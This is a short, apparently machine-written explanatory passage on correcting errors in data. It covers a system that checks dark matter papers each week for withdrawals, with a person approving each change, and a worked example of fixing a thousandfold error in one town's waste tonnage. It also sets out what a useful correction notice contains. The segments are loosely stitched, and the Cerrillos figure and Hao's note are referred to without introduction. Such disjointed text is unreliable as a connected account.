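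The dark matter system checks the papers it tracks for changes every week. The QUALIPHIDE experiment withdrew its paper on 23 July 2026, two days after the system had extracted a limit from it. The weekly check found the withdrawal and proposed removing the limit. Another check found that a measured limit in an early version of a paper had become a projection in the published version. A person decides whether to accept each change, which matters because a mistaken correction can spread too.

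Correcting the results that used the wrong figure can be harder than replacing the figure itself. Waste per person is also 1,000 times too large, so dividing by 1,000 corrects it. The number of residents per tonne is 1,000 times too small and needs multiplying by 1,000. A regional total needs a different correction because only one town's figure is wrong. If that town collected 54,000 tonnes and the other towns collected 300,000, the total should be 354,000 tonnes, but the wrong figure of 54 million makes it 54.3 million. That is about 153 times the correct total, so dividing it by 1,000 would make it far too small.

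A useful correction gives the old figure, the new figure and the cause of the error, so that users can redo their own calculations. Hao's note on Cerrillos gave all three, so anyone who had used the town's figure for another purpose could correct that work too.
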